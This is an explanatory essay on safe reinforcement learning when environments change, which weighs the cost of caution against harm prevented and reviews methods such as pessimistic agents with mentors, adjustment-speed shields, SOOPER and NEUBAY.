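A slow recovery costs reward, and caution has to prevent enough harm to pay for it. Suppose caution lowers the probability of a harm by Δp, the harm is as bad as losing D in reward, and recovery takes ΔT extra steps that each lose ℓ in reward. Caution is worth its cost when

$$\Delta p\cdot D>\Delta T\cdot\ell.$$

In the two-action example, raising λ from 1 to 2 delayed recovery by about 3,000 steps and lost 0.2 reward per step, or about 600 in total. If the stronger penalty eliminates a 1% risk of harm, it is worth using only if that harm is equivalent to losing more than 600/0.01 = 60,000 reward. The agent earns 0.6 per step once it has recovered, so it would need 100,000 steps to earn that much. The delay could easily be worth accepting to prevent a collision that injures someone, but not to prevent scratched paintwork.

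Caution can also make harm more likely. If the works send lorries onto the ring road, a penalty that keeps the delivery robot there loses reward and also increases risk, so Δp is negative. If the penalty prevents recovery altogether, ΔT is the rest of the robot's working life.

### Unknown risks and irreversible harm

The answer depends heavily on Δp, which is usually a guess. If the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the harm needed to justify a loss of 600 ranges from 600,000 down to 12,000. Experience narrows that range slowly, and each crossing exposes the robot to the risk being measured. The robot would need about 300 crossings without a collision to rule out a 1% risk per crossing with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out a risk of one in 10,000.

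Adding up rewards also assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses, and after an irreversible harm there may be no later gains. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore scores an agent by its chance of never causing a catastrophe. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened yet, the overall chance is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

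An agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

The same paper discusses a sum of irreversible damage as an alternative, but the usual standard for a good learner is too weak for this measure. Total regret that grows with the square root of the number of steps normally counts as success, because the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. If regret measures irreversible damage, an agent that meets this standard still keeps doing more damage. The paper instead uses a stricter standard, under which the total must shrink toward zero as the planned number of steps grows.

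Discounting also understates irreversible harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.6 per step forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. An agent that counts its own destruction only as lost reward would therefore treat it as a loss of 60, a thousandth of the harm in the calculation above. Designers have to include the rest of the harm as a penalty in the reward or impose a separate safety limit.

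An agent can't learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them, so someone else has to supply that knowledge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophic risk, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

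### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes a theoretical case for very strong caution. The paper's agent keeps a list of possible world-models, each a complete rule for what follows any history of actions and observations, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy whose worst expected return among those models is highest. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more pessimistic because it includes less likely models.

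Suppose the robot has two models of the rebuilt square, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the first, with weight 0.9, crossing is worth 0.6 and the ring road 0.3. In the second, with weight 0.1, the ring road is still worth 0.3, but crossing ends all reward forever. At β = 0.85, the robot considers only the more probable model and crosses. At β = 0.95, it has to include both models, so the worst case for crossing is 0 and the robot takes the ring road.

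This robot would never cross on its own, but at each step it can let a mentor choose, either a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value of following the mentor. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would cross, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The robot draws the favourable world-model 90% of the time, and there is then a 15% chance that the margin is below 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it defers on 13.5% of steps. Once the mentor crosses and rewards continue, the robot can rule out the disastrous model and cross by itself.

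Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor picks between them at random with equal probability. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

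The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. For each such event, the agent's list includes a doomsday model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. While that model is among those the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. If w_E is the doomsday model's initial weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

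$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it, but they must set β very high. If w_E is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. This is because the doomsday model's weight can drift downward as evidence comes in, and the agent has to keep considering the model until its weight falls to 0.00001, a hundredth of its initial value. The chance that the weight ever falls that far is at most 1%.

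These results depend on several assumptions. The true environment and the mentor's actual policy must both be among the possibilities the agent considers, true rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, and checking whether E has happened must not take more computation than the agent's class of models allows. The results also rely on trusting the mentor not to cause E. Even then, computing the agent's choices is intractable unless the class of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the agent's safety, but they do not test one.

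Unlike a penalty on ensemble disagreement, this pessimism about unprecedented events does not fade as the agent gathers ordinary safe experience. The doomsday model and the true model make identical predictions until E happens, so such experience cannot lower the doomsday model's weight relative to the true model's. The pessimism also applies as much to good unprecedented events, such as a new shortcut, as to bad ones. After a shift, the agent may therefore have to wait for the mentor to take the action that now works.

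### Does the guarantee survive a changing environment?

Cohen and Hutter's theorems formally cover the time after a change as well as before it, if the agent gives some weight from the start to a world-model that includes the change. Their world-models can depend on the whole history, so a single model can describe a city that rebuilds its square after 10,000 trips. Cohen and Hutter also rejected a simpler design, which copies whatever the mentor has done in the same state, because a change in the environment could make a previously safe action unsafe.

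But the guarantee does not limit recovery time. The agent catches up with its mentor in the limit, but it could still take a million bad steps after a change. No general bound on regret is possible in such environments, because they can contain traps that an agent cannot leave. In the inequality, the theorem limits the probability of harm but not ΔT.

Precedent also becomes less useful when the rules change. The robot has crossed the square many times, so "crossing the square" has a precedent even if the works have made it dangerous. "Crossing the square after the works" is unprecedented, and the theorem covers it too, but with its own w_E. If the agent's initial beliefs favour simple models, a doomsday model tied to such a specific event will probably start with less weight, and the same β will give a weaker guarantee. The mentor also has to know about the works, because a mentor who still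 follows the old map could lead the robot into the new danger. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it excludes events that the mentor causes.

### Tightening limits when change is too fast

A practical agent needs a way to judge when to be more careful. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes comparing how much the environment is about to change with how much change the agent has handled safely before.

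A neural network summarises recent transitions as a list of numbers, κ̂_t, that describes current conditions, and another network forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the two is the predicted change:

$$A_t=\lVert\hat\kappa_{t+10}-\hat\kappa_t\rVert.$$

The agent's capacity, C, comes from earlier training. Tomashevskiy collects the changes after which the average violation rate stayed below a tolerated level for 1,000 steps, and sets C at a high quantile of their sizes. The ratio of predicted change to capacity then sets the safety limit:

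$$\rho_t=\frac{A_t}{C+\epsilon},\qquad \tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\rho_t-1).$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, τ₀ is the normal limit on an action's predicted risk, and λ here sets how sharply the limit tightens. If C is 2, τ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, a predicted change of 2 or less has no effect on the limit. A change of 3 makes the ratio 1.5 and lowers the limit to 0.4, and a change of 7 lowers it to zero.

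The method uses the ratio in two ways. A shield replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds the limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a conservative fallback if none is permitted. The method also subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to both the action's predicted risk and how far the ratio exceeds 1, so the agent learns to avoid risky actions while conditions are changing fast.

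C is calculated only from the changes after which the agent did well. If the agent stayed safe after 10 out of 100 large changes, the calculation would leave out the 90 failures, and C could be large even though the agent usually fails after changes of that size. Measuring the share of safe recoveries at each size would avoid this problem.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic. Regimes differed in traffic density, speed and aggressiveness, and in how noisy the car's observations were. The simulation had a 50% chance of switching regimes at every step. Tomashevskiy trained a DQN agent with each variant for 20,000 steps, using ten random seeds. The table gives violation rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

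| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90 ± 0.69 | 8.40 ± 0.39 | 6.98 ± 0.54 |
| Reward adjustment only | 5.60 ± 2.18 | 4.15 ± 2.67 | 5.98 ± 0.54 |
| Shield only | 5.10 ± 1.18 | 3.35 ± 1.67 | 3.08 ± 0.64 |
| Both | 4.40 ± 1.03 | 5.35 ± 0.98 | 4.02 ± 0.31 |

Every variant of the method had fewer violations than the unprotected agent on every measure. The combination did best in the first 1,000 steps, though its interval overlaps with the shield's. The shield alone did best on the other two measures.

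These results do not measure recovery from a shift, because the regime changed every two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more. The late windows cover much the same experience as the early ones, except that they leave out the first 3,000 steps of training, when the agent had learned least. Tomashevskiy also tried slower switching, but even the slowest setting changed regime about every 100 steps. The combined method still had fewer early violations than the unprotected agent, though the margin varied.

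Some of the numbers also conflict with their definitions. The first column is the violation rate averaged over many 1,000-step windows, and the second is the highest rate in any such window. The average cannot exceed the maximum, but it does for the variant with only the reward adjustment and the variant with only the shield. The comparison with the unprotected agent may well hold after a correction, but the ranking of the variants is unreliable.

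The larger gap is that the paper reports neither intervention rates nor task rewards, although Tomashevskiy's software logged each time the shield intervened. A car that braked whenever the traffic changed could have produced the same fall in violations. The results are therefore evidence of the reduction in harm, the left-hand side of the inequality, but the paper doesn't measure the loss in performance on the right-hand side.

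A related method, LILAC+, combines a limit based on adaptation speed with limits that adjust to predicted conditions and the remaining safety budget. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), an unconstrained agent earned high reward but had substantially more safety violations. Fixed limits reduced violations but were still vulnerable to large changes in conditions. LILAC+ had the fewest violations and still earned a useful level of reward, which suggests that adaptive limits can improve safety without preventing the agent from doing its task.

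### Could tighter limits starve the agent of data?

The shield tightens when conditions are changing fast, which is when the agent most needs to learn what its actions now do. Blocking actions at that point could start the avoidance loop through a limit instead of a penalty. This is an inference from how the method works, and Tomashevskiy did not test it.

The loop would be weaker here in one respect, because the limit depends on the predicted change in conditions, not on how little the agent knows about a particular action. It therefore relaxes once the forecast settles, whether or not the agent has learned anything. This frees the agent to gather data, but it also lets the agent act under the normal limit even if it has learned little.

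Recalculating C while the shield is active could make this worse. The method counts a recovery as safe if violations stay low, and the shield keeps them low even if the agent's own policy is no better than before. More and larger changes would then count as safe recoveries, so C would rise and the shield would intervene less often. Testing frozen copies of the agent in a simulator with the shield off would show how much of the recovery came from the agent's policy rather than the shield.

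### Cautious about costs, curious about rewards

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) try to avoid leaving the agent with too little data by using uncertainty in two opposite ways. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a safe, conservative policy, perhaps from a simulator or old data, and trains a more ambitious policy alongside it. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the conservative policy. If the total is below the safety budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

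The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for the uncertainty σ of the learned model at every future step:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and the uncertainties add up to 2. Without discounting, the total at λ = 1 is 9 and the agent may explore. At λ = 2 it is 11, and the conservative policy takes over.

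When SOOPER trains the ambitious policy inside its learned model, it adds a reward bonus for the same uncertainty. The agent seeks out unfamiliar places but enters them only when the worst plausible cost fits within the budget. Imagined episodes end wherever the conservative policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This encourages the agent to find safe routes that earn more than the conservative policy would. As the agent learns, its uncertainty falls and the conservative policy takes over less often.

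Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode and its average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the initial policy is safe, the dynamics are smooth and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The budget limits the expected total cost, so the theorem does not rule out a single catastrophic accident.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER learned under different dynamics from those the conservative policy had trained under. It stayed within the safety limit throughout and did at least as well as any competitor that also stayed within it. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward without breaking the limit.

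Wendl and colleagues varied the pessimism parameter λ on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. Higher settings kept the agent within its limit more reliably but reduced performance, by an amount they describe as minor. This is the trade-off in the inequality, although they measured performance over training and not recovery time after a change.

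The choice of fallback also affected how quickly the agent learned. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find, and compared SOOPER with a method that braked whenever an action looked unsafe. Both started from the same pretrained policy and stayed safe, but the braking agent learned more slowly. Wendl and colleagues attribute SOOPER's advantage to a fallback policy that also guides exploration. The delivery robot may likewise learn more by taking a slow but familiar street when in doubt than by stopping.

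In all these tests, the dynamics changed before online learning began and then stayed fixed. A change during learning would undermine the guarantee, because SOOPER's theory keeps only the models that are consistent with every batch of data so far, and after a shift the true dynamics may no longer be among them. As with UNIQ, plentiful old data could also keep the uncertainty low in places that have become dangerous.

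### The case against explicit conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that an agent can often handle its uncertainty without a penalty. Where a robust agent plans for the worst plausible model, a Bayesian agent maximises its average return over all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

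where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m and 𝒟 is the dataset. The policy also remembers what has happened so far in the episode, so it can work out which model fits and change its behaviour accordingly.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms 100 times, and its old data cover only one of them, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty on uncertainty always picks that arm. A Bayesian agent tries the other arm for a while and then keeps whichever looks better. Suppose it makes ten trials and then always decides correctly. If the new arm gives 0.1 on average, the agent loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 in expected reward compared with always picking the known arm. If the new arm gives 0.9, the agent gains 100 × 0.4 = 40. The loss is smaller because the agent can stop using a bad arm, which a fixed penalty doesn't take into account. The advantage of trying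 the new arm disappears if a single trial could do irreversible harm.

The full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the old data and treats them as equally probable. Each imagined episode takes place in one of these models, and a policy with a long memory learns to do well across all of them. To limit overestimation without a penalty, it uses imagined episodes that often run for hundreds of steps and stop only where the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 10 in the value estimate at the end of an imagined episode adds 9.5 to the training target after five steps but only 0.8 after 256.

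Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the best average score so far on seven of them, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. On 12 datasets from simulated running and walking robots, it averaged 80.1, close to the best competitor's 83.6. On nine others with narrower data, it averaged 64.7 against 73.3. It did worst in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor.

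Its success depended on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and on five of seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This fits the two-armed example, since an agent gains most from trying new actions when the recorded ones are poor. Narrow data may give the models too little information to represent the alternatives well.

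The researchers also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its strength. The last two rows leave out tasks where the method scored about zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and walking (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Running and walking, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
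| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a penalty was useless or harmful. However, the comparison favours λ = 0 (no penalty), because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that version, using its performance in the real test environment. A penalty also helped on some individual datasets, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one Hopper dataset.

None of these environments changed, so the results do not show that a Bayesian agent recovers faster from a shift. NEUBAY's training prepares it for uncertainty about places the data cover poorly. If the old logs cover the market square well, all 100 models will probably predict the old layout, and the robot will have had no practice discovering a new one. Each imagined episode also uses only one model, so the agent never trains on a change partway through an episode.

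Rare harm is a problem for this approach too. In principle, a Bayesian agent needs no extra caution if its models include the harmful outcome, because a sufficiently bad outcome lowers the average return even if it is unlikely. But with 100 equally weighted models, the smallest probability NEUBAY can give to any one model is 1%, and if the old data contain no accidents, there may be no model that predicts one. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this by giving every model that predicts disaster some weight from the start, but it needs a mentor and an impractical amount of computation. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.
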